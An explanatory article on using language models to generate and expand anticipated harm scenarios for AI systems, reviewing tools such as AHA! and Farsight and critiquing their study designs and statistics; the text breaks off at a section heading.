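# Using Language Models to Generate and Expand Anticipated Harm Scenarios

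## Anticipating harm before deployment, and why language models were tried

Harm anticipation means working out whom an AI system might hurt, and how, before it goes into use. Companies and auditors have mostly done this by hand, in meetings and on forms. Since 2023 researchers have also used language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, for part of the work. A designer types in a short description of the planned system (a deployment scenario), and the model returns a list of people who may suffer from it, ways it may go wrong and harms that may follow. These lists are long and take little effort to produce, but it is less clear whether they widen what designers think about or mostly repeat the familiar worries and biases of the training text.

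### What a harm scenario contains

A harm scenario has three parts: someone who is harmed, a use or failure of the system that causes the harm, and a consequence. For example, a system that ranks job applicants might misread a nurse's foreign degree and rank her last, so she gets no interview. "The ranking could be biased" is not a harm scenario because it leaves out who is harmed and what happens. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as adverse experiences in people's lives that result from a system's operation in the world. Under that definition, the nurse's harm is the lost interview, while the misread degree is only the error that led to it.

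*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) sorts the people involved into direct and indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders, such as a job applicant and a hiring manager, use the system or feel its effects immediately. Indirect stakeholders, such as the applicant's family, future applicants and society at large, feel its effects through someone else or as part of a wider group.

A system can harm these people in several ways. Most obviously, it can make an error, but it can also do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. If the ranking favors people who resemble current staff, and current staff all followed the same career path, people who changed careers at forty drop down the list even though nothing has malfunctioned. Misuse is use by someone who intends harm or has a purpose the designers did not accept, such as a manager who ranks existing employees to choose whom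 to dismiss. A downstream harm comes later or through other people, often as a result of an earlier harm. For example, the nurse stays out of work and falls behind on the rent, and her children have to change schools.

Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, a guide for product teams, offers fill-in-the-blank sentences for harms from intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse (Microsoft uses "misuse" only for malicious actors). Each sentence has blanks for the feature, the stakeholder and the harm, but not for what happens next, so identifying downstream harms depends on someone thinking to ask about them.

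*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) analyzes an incident database, a public collection of reported AI harms and failures. Model reliability failures make up more than half of the cases, 30.9% involve irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance, and 15.1% involve both kinds of problem. A designer who looks only for model errors would miss many of these cases.

### Why designers miss harms

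In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) borrow the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It describes a picture of the future that is too simple to capture the complexity of what actually happens. They conjecture that this is often why researchers and practitioners fail to foresee harms. They had new material to examine because NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had just begun to require authors to describe the possible bad effects of their work.

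A study of preprints of 35 NeurIPS papers found that some authors counted only war, mass disaster or an obstacle to deployment as harm, and some left all responsibility with whoever might use the method later. In one statement, the authors conceded that their method might fail in extreme circumstances and confuse engineers, then ruled out any ethical or social consequences. Others did better by naming particular people at risk, such as crowdworkers who annotate data for a living, or by admitting that they could not tell. The study lists these themes without counting them, so it doesn't show how common they are.

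Boyarskaya and colleagues also quote David Collingridge's dilemma of control, which explains why the omission matters so much. Nobody can see why a technology should change while it is still easy to change, and by the time the reason is plain, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Harms are hard to imagine, and Buçinca and colleagues point out that the job of anticipating them usually falls to engineers and project managers who have little time and no training for it. Even those who are keen to do it tend to come from similar backgrounds. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies whose job was to assess such risks, and even these specialists lacked time and the right people. An AI ethicist said that "we have inherent blind spots on the team". One product manager explained that people with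 the needed expertise generally sit outside the team, so somebody has to find them and teach them the product before they can help with brainstorming. Product teams are also rewarded for launching products.

Non-specialists may not consider harms at all. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build prototypes by writing instructions for language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said that they usually considered harms while writing, compared with three of the four who had that expertise. The sample is tiny and comes from one company, and practice has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found more awareness, firmer routines and wider use of toolkits, but still too little expertise, training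 and organisational support. Most of those studies rely on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Corporate filings show which harms companies disclose. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved. Claude Opus 5.5 did the coding, and people checked samples. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before nor after the incident. Disclosure leaned heavily towards malfunctions, covering the risk type of 67% of system failures but 2% of social system harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. This is weak evidence of which harms companies foresee, because they only have to disclose risks that matter to investors and may well foresee others.

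### The manual tools

Before language models, the usual remedy was a form or procedure that made people consider cases they would otherwise skip. The model-based methods automate parts of these tools.

An ethical matrix is a table with stakeholders down the side and ethical concerns, or ways the system can go wrong, across the top. It began in food biotechnology. The algorithmic auditor Cathy O'Neil, in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), starts from the question "For whom could this fail?" She fixes the use case, asks each stakeholder group directly how the system could fail or succeed for them, and then measures the concerns to decide which are urgent. A tool that uses a model to fill in the cell for a group such as applicants removes the need to find applicants, but it also leaves out what they would have said.

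Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from engineering, where it has served for space shuttles and nuclear plants. Rismani and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. List what the system has to do.
2. List the ways each function can fail.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
5. List the checks that could catch the failure and score detection.
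6. Multiply the three scores into a risk priority number.
7. Decide on actions, starting with the highest numbers.

Suppose the hiring system treats a two-year career break as missing experience. With severity 7, occurrence 6 and detection 8, the risk priority number is 336. An upload page that crashes in plain view might get 3 × 6 × 1 = 18. The product makes sense only if the detection score is high for failures that are hard to notice, as it usually is in engineering practice. FMEA starts from failure modes, so a ranking that works as designed but still pushes career changers down the list has no place in the table. Buçinca and colleagues chose the ethical matrix over FMEA for the related reason that FMEA centres on the system and leaves out much of its effect on people.

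Microsoft's harms modelling is looser. The company calls it an informal framework and likens it to security threat modelling, in which engineers work out how an attacker might get in. A team using it lists its stakeholders, from project sponsors to bystanders and future generations, and writes harms with the fill-in sentences. The team rates these harms in a table with Microsoft's columns for severity, scale, probability and frequency.

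A taxonomy supplies the kinds of harm to look for. Shelby and colleagues built theirs from 172 articles and frameworks and arrived at five:

- Representational harms: the system repeats demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a social group.
- Allocative harms: people lose opportunities or money. A ranking that prefers men's résumés belongs here.
- Quality-of-service harms: the system works worse for some groups than for others.
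- Interpersonal harms: the technology damages relations between people or communities.
- Social system harms: inequality grows or institutions become less stable.

They acknowledge that the list frees a team from relying on whoever happens to be present, but can also hinder imagination by drawing attention away from harms it leaves out. Boyarskaya and colleagues similarly complained that checklists tend to be general and to hide the norms of the people who wrote them.

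### How a language model produces a list

All of these tools still need people to fill them in, and most teams lack people with the time and varied experience to do it. A language model is worth trying because it costs little per question and its training text includes accounts of nurses, landlords, recruiters and many other people the designers have never met. Buçinca and colleagues add that full assessments are so expensive that most policies recommend them only for high-risk systems, so a cheaper method could cover ordinary systems too.

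The text that a person gives the model is the prompt. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random in proportion to them (this is sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the cycle until the answer ends. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest tokens. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

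$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a language model is completing the phrase "the rejected applicant may lose", and "income" is nine times as likely as "custody" at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the ratio rises to 81 to 1, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 3 to 1. Higher temperatures produce more unusual harms, but also more nonsense.

Buçinca and colleagues ran GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at a temperature of 0.95, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, and generated three completions for each case. They also included a few harms of their own in the prompt as examples. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) gives a more recent prompt, written for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of April 2025. The prompt has the model act as an expert in a brainstorming exercise and give one risk in under ten words, choosing from six categories. It also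 includes an example of a good answer, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality", and a bad one, "Creates bias in the system". Examples like these make the answers more specific, but they may also pull them towards résumés and names, and the six fixed categories reintroduce the taxonomy's paradox. OpenAI has since replaced both models, though newer ones still write token by token.

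Sampling a language model repeatedly is an easy way to get a broad list of harms, but the list may still be incomplete. If a harm has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any single answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is about 10% after a hundred answers and 63% after a thousand. A harm that the training text barely mentions may be far less likely to appear, and harms from new technology, or to people who are rarely written about, are likely to be of this kind. The list itself doesn't show what is missing. Repetition shows only that the model has exhausted its usual answers, which can happen long before it has listed all the real harms. Coverage, the share of relevant harms that a list includes, can be measured only against a list from another source.

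### From a description to a reviewed list

The methods of 2023 to 2026 differ a good deal, but most follow some stretch of the same sequence.

1. Somebody describes the system: it ranks applicants for hospital jobs from their résumés, and a recruiter sees the top twenty.
2. The model lists stakeholders and uses, including uses that nobody planned. ExploreGen, as *RiskLens* (2026) describes it, generates possible uses and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act.
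3. The model writes harms for particular stakeholders and particular uses or failures. AHA! crosses stakeholders with system errors in an ethical matrix, while Farsight branches from an application to its uses, then to stakeholders and harms.
4. The model expands a harm into its later consequences, or into a short story.
5. People, or a second model, throw out duplicates and nonsense and rate what remains.
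6. People review the survivors, correct them, add what they find missing and decide what to do.

Asking only for "the harms of this system" leaves both the victim and the failure up to the model, which will tend to repeat the most likely pairing. Specifying a stakeholder, such as the hiring manager or the family, before asking for harms leads the model to different ones. However, mistakes carry forward, since a stakeholder missing from step 2 has no harms in step 3. Buçinca and colleagues corrected the model's stakeholder lists by hand before generating harms.

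The obvious place for the reviewed list is an impact assessment, a document in which a team records a system's expected effects before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* has a table with a row for each stakeholder and columns for potential benefits and harms, so the team can enter generated scenarios almost unaltered. *ECHO* (2025), which presents a participatory method for anticipating harms, links such work to the risk- and impact-assessment requirements of the EU AI Act.

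Engineers can also use a scenario to change the system itself. They can turn the nurse's case into a requirement that the software pass an application to a recruiter when it cannot classify the degree. They can also turn it into a test by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the country of the degree and comparing the ranks. Safety engineers have long turned scenarios into requirements and tests. Rismani and colleagues describe system theoretic process analysis, in which a team maps who or what controls each part of a system, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and derives requirements, operator training, test cases and audits from them.

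If the hiring system is an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through other software, harm scenarios can also help set its goals and limits. For example, the limits might allow the agent to draft rejection letters but not send them without a recruiter's approval, and forbid it to search for applicants' social media accounts.

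## Crossing stakeholders with system errors

AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI) fills in an ethical matrix, a grid of stakeholders against system errors. Each cell describes how one error could harm one stakeholder. Buçinca and colleagues asked both GPT-3 and crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) to describe these harms, so their study compares the model's answers with those of ordinary people.

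### Building the grid

The process starts with a one-sentence description of the system. In the hiring example, a tech company wants to scan résumés and predict whether each applicant is a good fit for an opening. The researchers wrote the list of eleven stakeholders for this case themselves: the applicant, other applicants, future applicants, the hiring manager, the HR team, the company, the developers, the applicant's family and friends, applicants from racial or ethnic minorities, women, and women from those minorities. They put the list into GPT-3's prompt as a worked example, and the model then wrote lists for four other systems: one that screens loan applications, one that removes toxic posts from social media, one that scans employees' emails for toxic language, and one that searches medical records for a disease.

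GPT-3 seems to have followed the example closely. Developers, family and friends, and the same three demographic groups appear in all five lists, and none of the lists mentions disabled or older people. The model may also have added new entries, such as content moderators and health insurers, but the researchers published only their edited versions of its lists, so it is hard to tell which entries came from the model.

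The columns come from four choices with two options each:

- False positive or false negative: the hiring system passes an unqualified applicant or rejects a qualified one.
- One-time or accumulated: it makes the error once or keeps making it.
- Egregious or unspecified: it rejects the top candidate in the field, or the severity stays open.
- Harm named or left open: the question concerns a particular kind of harm, such as financial strain, or any harm at all.

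This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 columns, so the hiring grid has 176 cells.

Each cell becomes a vignette, a short fictional situation for someone to complete. The vignette addresses the reader as the stakeholder, describes the error and breaks off at "you may be harmed because". Buçinca and colleagues chose the second person because psychologists have found that people tend to avoid the effort of empathy. In pilots, crowd workers seemed to engage more deeply with vignettes about "you" than with vignettes about a character called Joey.

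The hospital system that ranks nurses needs one adjustment, because a ranking is not a yes or a no. Suppose that anyone outside the recruiter's top twenty counts as rejected. A few completed cells might then read:

| You are... | The system wrongly rejects a qualified nurse | The system wrongly passes an unqualified nurse |
|---|---|---|
| the applicant | Nobody tells you why, so you pay for a course you don't need. | You start on a ward beyond your experience and give a patient the wrong dose. |
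| the hiring manager | Your ward stays short of staff while a good nurse is out of work. | You take the blame for her mistakes. |
| the applicant's family | You take a second job to cover the rent. | She comes home exhausted and afraid of losing her licence. |
| future applicants | You hear that the hospital ignores degrees like yours and never apply. | The hospital adds an entrance test, and you have to pay for it. |

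The published completions tend to be plainer. In one, a hiring manager has to answer for unqualified workers' mistakes, and in another, relatives are frustrated by a loved one's rejection.

### What people and GPT-3 wrote

The researchers hired English-speaking crowd workers in North America in the summer of 2022. Three workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed each one three times. On average, the researchers flagged about 40% of the responses to each task as spam or careless work and asked for replacements. They kept the work of 98 people.

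The experiment produced 4,113 completions across the five systems. One researcher labelled them by type of harm and another grouped the labels, resulting in over 50 codes, such as "opportunity loss" and "scapegoat", in eight categories. Seven categories cover allocative harms, representational harms, quality of service, well-being, legal and reputational damage, loss of rights or agency, and harm to society. The eighth covers everything else.

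Only 7% of the completions were not meaningful, in that they made no sense or described no harm. Crowd workers wrote 63% of those, even after the researchers had removed the spammers. The 7% figure somewhat understates the share of weak answers, because vague ones counted as meaningful. "It is bad things to the loan applicants", for example, was coded as an underspecified harm in the leftover category. Nobody rated whether the harms were likely or serious. To check relevance, Buçinca and colleagues compared the five systems and found sensible differences. Hiring and loans drew mainly allocative harms, for example, while diagnosis drew more complaints about quality of service. This shows that the answers followed the scenario, but a generic worry about lost income would also pass this check.

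To measure diversity, the researchers counted how many different codes each source produced for each stakeholder, then averaged the counts.

| System | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email scanning | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

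(For hiring, the paper's chart gives 14.2 for both together and its table 13.58. The chart is probably right, since an average of eleven whole numbers cannot come to 13.58.)

Neither GPT-3 nor people clearly did better on any system, but they tended to produce different harms. GPT-3's scenarios more often involved quality of service, allocation and well-being, while people's more often involved legal trouble, damaged reputations and representational harms such as stereotyping. These differences were modest, at most about 11 percentage points for any category in any one system, and the overall difference for the hiring system was not statistically significant.

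The comparison is also uneven because GPT-3's prompt included the full stakeholder list and a few sample harms written by the researchers, who don't mention giving the workers either. Each harm coded as underspecified also adds one to the total, just as a new, precise harm does.

All of this concerns a model from 2020. *ECHO* later gave a similar grid to GPT-4 and 251 students, for hiring and disease diagnosis, but pooled the model's answers with the students' instead of comparing them. It therefore does not show which harms a newer model lists most often or misses.

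### Which wording changed the harms

Naming a harm changed the answers for all five systems. For example, allocative harms became more common when a hiring or loan vignette mentioned financial strain. This mostly confirms that answers from both people and models depend on the question. Naming a harm helps a team with a particular worry, but half of the grid's columns do this, so half of the grid steers answers towards harms that somebody has already thought of.

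The type of harm also depended on the direction of the error. In content moderation and email scanning, missed toxic messages led to more representational harms, while false alarms led to more allocative ones. The effect was weaker in hiring and diagnosis and absent in loans. The hiring result ($p = 0.03$) is weak evidence because the researchers ran twenty such tests.

Neither the severity of an error nor whether it happened once or repeatedly made a significant difference for any system. The wording of the vignettes may explain why repetition had no effect. For content moderation, the one-time version began "If the system determines a post contains toxic language when it does not", and the repeated version changed "a post" to "posts", which a crowd worker could easily miss. Buçinca and colleagues accept that the difference may have been too faint and suggest adding the word "often".

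Even "often" may not give enough detail for harms that build up slowly. A vignette could instead describe how long the error has gone on and what has changed in that time. For example, it could say that the hospital has used the ranking for four years, nurses with foreign degrees have rarely reached the top twenty, and two recruitment agencies have stopped sending them. The respondent can then continue that history instead of inventing one from a plural noun.

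The coding would also have to change. If one nurse loses a single interview and another leaves the profession after forty rejections, both have lost an opportunity, so both could get the same code. A test that compares categories would miss the difference. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-3 or the crowd can imagine cumulative harm. To find out, a researcher would need clearer vignettes and a record of how long each harm lasts and how many people it reaches.

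*ECHO* is even less able to capture slow harms. Its columns are five kinds of bias, such as unrepresentative data or a poor proxy, and respondents tick harms on a list drawn from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. The list omits social system harms because they are too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions. This makes the answers easier to act on, but respondents can't record harms such as a gradual loss of trust in hospital hiring.

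### Whether two sources beat one

People and GPT-3 together produced 28% to 36% more kinds of harm per stakeholder than the better of the two alone. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that combining the sources gives more diverse harms, but the combined set is also larger. Each stakeholder has 16 cells, so three completions per cell give up to 48 completions from each source and up to 96 from both. A combined list can never contain fewer kinds of harm than either source's list, so comparing them was almost certain to show an increase.

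Buçinca and colleagues don't control for this or say how many completions came from each source. A full grid for all five systems would have contained a little over 6,000 completions, and they don't explain why they analysed only 4,113.

A simple model shows how much size alone could do. If harm type $k$ has probability $p_k$ of appearing in any one completion, the expected number of different types after $n$ independent completions is

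$$D(n) = \sum_k \left[1 - (1 - p_k)^n\right]$$

In an invented example, a source has 8 common types with a probability of 10% each and 20 rare types with a probability of 1% each. It produces an average of 15.6 types after 48 completions and 20.4 after 96, 31% more. Two identical sources could therefore produce a gain as large as AHA!'s.

People and GPT-3 favoured different harms, although the averages imply that they shared more than half of their types, so mixing them probably accounts for some of the gain. The size of that share depends on how quickly one source starts to repeat itself, and studies of other kinds of ideas have found different rates. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 200 ideas for student products were more varied when they came from students than when they came from GPT-4. As the number of AI ideas rose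 from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range and came close to the human level, though a few areas that people had explored stayed hard to reach. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports much faster repetition, with only about 200 of 4,000 generated ideas on a research topic not being near-duplicates of earlier ones. The tasks and measures differ, and neither study concerns harms. Still, AHA! collected so few completions per stakeholder that either source might well have produced new harms if more had been collected.

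The existing data could answer much of this question. For a given stakeholder, a researcher could draw 24 completions at random from each source, count the types in the combined 48, and compare that count with the counts for 48 completions from people alone and 48 from GPT-3 alone. Repeating the draw many times would average out chance variation.

A new experiment could give every group 96 completions, with one group's written only by people, another's only by a model, and a third's half by each. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) found that different prompts to a model produce ideas with relatively little overlap, so a fourth group could use only a model but draw half of its completions from a second, differently worded prompt. If people plus a model beat that group as well, the people are adding something that the model doesn't supply by itself. If not, a team that only wants a longer list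 could do without crowd workers, who were paid about $15 an hour and whose answers had to be screened for spam. The experiment would need a current model, since newer models may repeat themselves at a different rate than GPT-3.

### What professionals made of the lists

Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine people with experience in responsible AI, whom they found through professional networks and referrals. Seven worked at a large technology company and two were professors. Each interviewee first thought up harms for a system without help and then browsed AHA!'s list of harms for the same system.

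All nine pointed to sensible harms that they believed they would have missed. One had not considered the stress on content moderators, and another had not connected a refused loan with mental health. A third was surprised that scanning employees' emails might reduce their motivation. These harms are ordinary, and a row labelled "content moderators" may be enough to bring their stress to mind, so the grid itself probably explains part of the result. The crowd workers may explain another part, because the list mixed their answers with GPT-3's.

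People also misjudge what they would have thought of with more time. The researchers had recorded the harms each interviewee listed on their own, but they don't report how many of AHA!'s harms were missing from those lists. The interviews are good evidence that experts found AHA!'s list useful, but weaker evidence that it showed them harms they would have missed.

The interviewees considered some of the harms out of scope. One said that distress comes with applying for jobs anyway and would not blame the software for it.

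A bigger worry was the length of the lists. AHA! produced about 820 completions per system. At twenty seconds each, reading them would take more than four and a half hours, not counting the time needed to decide what to do about them. One interviewee feared that filtering would become the real work, and Buçinca and colleagues agree that the tool may replace the problem of thinking up harms with a demanding review. Others liked the volume because a long list might persuade an executive to pay for legal help or safety work. That is a reasonable tactic, but the number of completions doesn't measure risk, since a model can describe the same harm in many ways.

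The interviewees also had an easier task than most product teams would. They browsed harms in an interactive tool that grouped them by stakeholder and by categories the researchers had assigned by hand. This sorting is optional in the framework. A team that skipped it would have to read the raw text, and a team that gave the job to a second model would have to check that model's work. *ECHO* avoids free text by using multiple-choice answers, but then nobody can report a harm that isn't on the list.

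Some interviewees wanted more help choosing. One asked for severity scores and a suggested remedy for each harm. Another objected that the scores would depend on somebody's values. Buçinca and colleagues mostly agree with the objection and advise caution about automating such choices. They also want teams to list harms before discussing remedies, so that they don't settle on one problem too early. One interviewee with long experience reviewing impact assessments said teams tend to concentrate on solving problems, so they often present a harm together with its solution.

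The interviewees disagreed most about when to use the tool. Some had watched untrained teams struggle with an empty form and wanted AHA! to give them a start. Others thought a team should struggle a little first, because people who begin with a finished list may copy it into the form and learn nothing. One interviewee made both points. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the tool mainly as a second check, but would also give it to people who don't know where to begin. Their interviews can't show which order works better, because everyone brainstormed first. Later experiments, such as *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, address that question. Using the tool second makes the review easier, since a team can skip whatever is already on its own list.

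### Harms without an error

Every column of the grid starts from a system error. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out harms from intended use, especially when the task itself makes no sense, such as predicting criminality from a person's face. The grid also leaves out malicious use. In the hospital example, career changers drop down the list because the ranking works as designed, so no column covers their case.

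A few harms from misuse appeared anyway. One completion described somebody sending toxic emails from a colleague's laptop to get the colleague fired. In pilot runs, both the workers and GPT-3 described problematic uses when the vignettes didn't say what would happen after the system flagged an email. The researchers wanted consequences, so they added that the system would notify the employee's manager. The vaguer wording might have been more useful for a team worried about misuse.

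Part of the gap is easy to fill. A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and AHA! covers only the errors. A column for correct rejections would cover harms to a nurse who really isn't ready for the job. For instance, she might get no explanation and keep applying for posts that she has no chance of getting. Misuse is harder to add, because someone has to think of a specific misuse, such as managers using the ranking to choose whom to dismiss, before adding a column for it.

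## Branching from an application to its uses, misuses and harms

Farsight, which Wang and colleagues built at Google, has the language model PaLM 2 suggest how people might use or misuse an application, including in ways its developers never planned. For each use or misuse, it then lists the people it could affect and the harms they may suffer.

The tool is for people who build applications by writing prompts, many of whom have no background in AI. It runs inside the program where they write the prompt, so they don't have to stop and open a separate form.

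### Growing the tree

Farsight draws its output as a tree with four layers:

1. The developer writes a prompt, and the model summarises what the application does. The developer corrects the summary, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. The developer clicks the root, and the model writes six uses: two intended, two high-stakes and two misuses.
3. The developer clicks a use, and the model lists five stakeholders, three direct and two indirect.
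4. The developer clicks a stakeholder, and the model writes a harm. It also sorts the harm into one of the five types in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

Opening every branch gives 6 × 5 = 30 harms. The developer can add, delete or rewrite boxes. After rewriting a box, they can have the model regenerate everything below it. Some harm boxes are empty except for a changing hint, such as "increased labor?", which encourages people to write their own harms.

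The three labels can overlap, and some uses fit none of them well. Wang and colleagues define intended uses as those the developers are aiming for, high-stakes uses as those in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and misuse as exploitation by malicious actors. A system that ranks nurses for hospital jobs is arguably both intended and high-stakes. A manager who uses it to decide which current nurses to dismiss may have no malicious intent, so that use doesn't fit any label well. The researchers accept that the right label depends on the setting and the local rules. The labels are still useful as a quota, because showing two uses of each kind keeps ordinary uses from filling the list.

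### A tree for a toxicity classifier

One of the applications in the researchers' study was a toxicity classifier, a prompt that labels sentences as toxic or non-toxic for a social media moderation tool. The published tree for it has three harms per stakeholder instead of one, or 90 in all. This table shows the six uses with one shortened harm from each:

| Use | Label | One of the generated harms |
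|---|---|---|
| Moderators find toxic posts | Intended | Advertisers lose revenue when content comes down |
| Customer service agents identify abusive customers | Intended | Agents lose the skill of recognising abuse themselves |
| Police look for potential terrorists | High-stakes | People falsely identified lose jobs or housing |
| The military looks for potential insurgents | High-stakes | Civilians wrongly identified lose freedom or property |
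| Hate groups look for recruits | Misuse | People the groups target face harassment or threats |
| Scammers look for victims | Misuse | The victim's bank loses its customers' trust |

The hate-group branch shows why it helps to start from uses. Software that finds hateful posts for removal also finds the people who write them, whom a hate group might want to meet. AHA!'s grid has no column for this misuse because the classifier makes no error.

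The model generated different uses for different people. Some participants in the study saw a branch in which HR departments screen job applicants for toxic behaviour. Most of them hadn't expected this use, and they first had to work out how it would happen. Several pictured an employer running the classifier on applicants' social media accounts, while one could only imagine it reading cover letters. One participant saw the harm "job applicants might be unfairly rejected" and reasoned that if the classifier misjudges under-represented groups more often, it would also hurt the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Another connected two branches and suggested that hate groups who felt censored might send moderators death threats.

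The 90 harms vary in quality, though. In eight of them, somebody "may feel frustrated or anxious". Nine aren't harms to the stakeholder, because the stakeholder is the hate group, the scammer or the insurgency, and the "harm" is that it recruits more people, makes more money or avoids detection. This happens because the layout requires a harm for every stakeholder and counts the culprit as one. In some branches, the harms also don't match the application. For example, one harm is that the company might be liable for hate speech "generated by its AI product", but the application is a classifier, which only labels text that other people have written.

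### What a missing use takes with it

Every harm in the tree depends on the boxes above it. The chance that harm $h$ to stakeholder $s$ appears under use $u$ is

$$P(u) \times P(s \mid u) \times P(h \mid u, s)$$

Suppose that in one tree out of five, the model proposes that a manager uses the application to rank current nurses and decide whom to dismiss. If half of those trees list the nurses who keep their jobs as stakeholders, and half of those mention their heavier workload, the harm appears in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of trees. Asking for more harms per stakeholder can raise the last factor towards 1, but this can't bring the total above 10%. To raise it further, the developer has to ask for more stakeholders or more uses.

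Leaving a use out of the toxicity tree also removes five stakeholders and fifteen harms, whereas leaving a stakeholder out of a grid removes only one row. Some of the missing harms would turn up elsewhere in a tree, since lost income, for example, can follow from almost any use of a hiring system. The team would still miss the harms specific to the omitted use, which are probably the ones it was least likely to think of.

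Participants in the study most often named imagining uses as the hardest part of the work, so the layer where an omission matters most is also the hardest for people to check. Still, six uses take less than a minute to read, so a team would do well to review and add to them before opening any branch.

### The incident alert

Developers who never think about harm won't open a tree, so Farsight also has a small warning symbol that is always on the screen. Each time the developer runs the prompt, Farsight converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then compares this list with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database. The similarity between a prompt $a$ and a report $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

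$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Farsight treats a report as irrelevant if it scores below 0.69, remotely relevant from 0.69 to 0.75, and moderately relevant above that. The symbol shows how many reports fall into the two relevant groups and becomes more noticeable as the alert level rises. Clicking it opens a sidebar with up to 30 of the closest reports and a few generated uses and harms.

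Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds using 1,000 prompts that people at Google had written. The similarity between a prompt and its closest report was below 0.69 for 20% of the prompts and below 0.75 for 70%, so about 80% would bring up at least one report and about 30% a moderately relevant one, however safe or dangerous the applications were. The alert shows how close a prompt is to past news coverage compared with other prompts at Google. The researchers offer this only as a stand-in for risk and don't report whether prompts with a higher alert level led to more harm.

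News coverage is an incomplete guide to possible harms. A prompt for ranking nurses would probably match useful stories about biased hiring software, but a dangerous application in a field that journalists haven't covered would match very little. For a maths tutor, Farsight returned articles about chatbots making things up, which some participants found too general to help. For the toxicity classifier, it often returned a story about biased sentiment analysis (software that judges whether a text is positive or negative), and some participants saw the connection at once while others passed over it. Participants rated the incident panel lower than Farsight's other features.

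*RiskLens* tries to make the matching more precise. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes each product and each incident by eight features, including the technology, the field and the intended users. A ranking model then gives each shared feature a learned weight and adds the similarity of the texts. A judging model rated the resulting incidents above those from a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons, and the researchers checked a sample of these judgements against people's. However, the ranking model learned from relevance scores that GPT-4o generated, so the result may partly reflect agreement between language models. The 21 people who tried the system also wanted it to consider factors such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, which can differ between products with very similar descriptions.

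### Whether people found more harms

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of a feature that shortens emails, without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes on the toxicity classifier using one of three tools, and up to ten minutes on a feature that summarises articles, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, fourteen used Farsight Lite (which has the alert and the sidebar but no tree), and fourteen used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Twenty-eight of the participants also did a fourth task, the maths tutor, with a different tool. In total, participants listed 989 harms.

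The number of harms that people listed without help rose by an average of 2.42 after they used Farsight and 3.00 after Farsight Lite. It fell by an average of 0.14 after the guide.

The researchers tested whether each of these changes differed from zero. The change was statistically significant in both Farsight groups but not in the guide group, but this does not test whether Farsight beat the guide. Comparing the groups matters because everyone moved from emails to articles and had practised in between. An easier task or the practice could have raised the counts without any help from the tool, and only the guide group provides a check on that.

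A direct test of the two groups would probably have favoured Farsight. The reported p-values (0.0028 and 0.0003) imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of around two harms. If the guide group varied about as much, a gap of roughly 2.6 harms between groups of fourteen is unlikely to be due to chance. But three people in the guide group listed fewer harms than before, and the researchers suspect that the guide had tired them, so part of the gap may reflect fatigue.

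Wang and colleagues write that the full version, which includes the tree, was more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures. Yet the number of harms participants listed on their own rose more in the Lite group (3.00) than in the full-version group (2.42). With fourteen people in each group, this difference means little, but it gives no reason to think that the tree helps people list more harms.

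While people were using the tools, both versions of Farsight led to about four more harms per person than the guide. These counts include harms that the model wrote and the participant selected, whereas people with the guide had to think of and write every harm themselves. The instructions told participants to keep only harms that they agreed with and would report to colleagues, so the result is decent evidence that people find many of the model's harms worth keeping. It doesn't show that they thought of more harms themselves, and the unaided counts are better evidence on that question.

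### A change in how people searched

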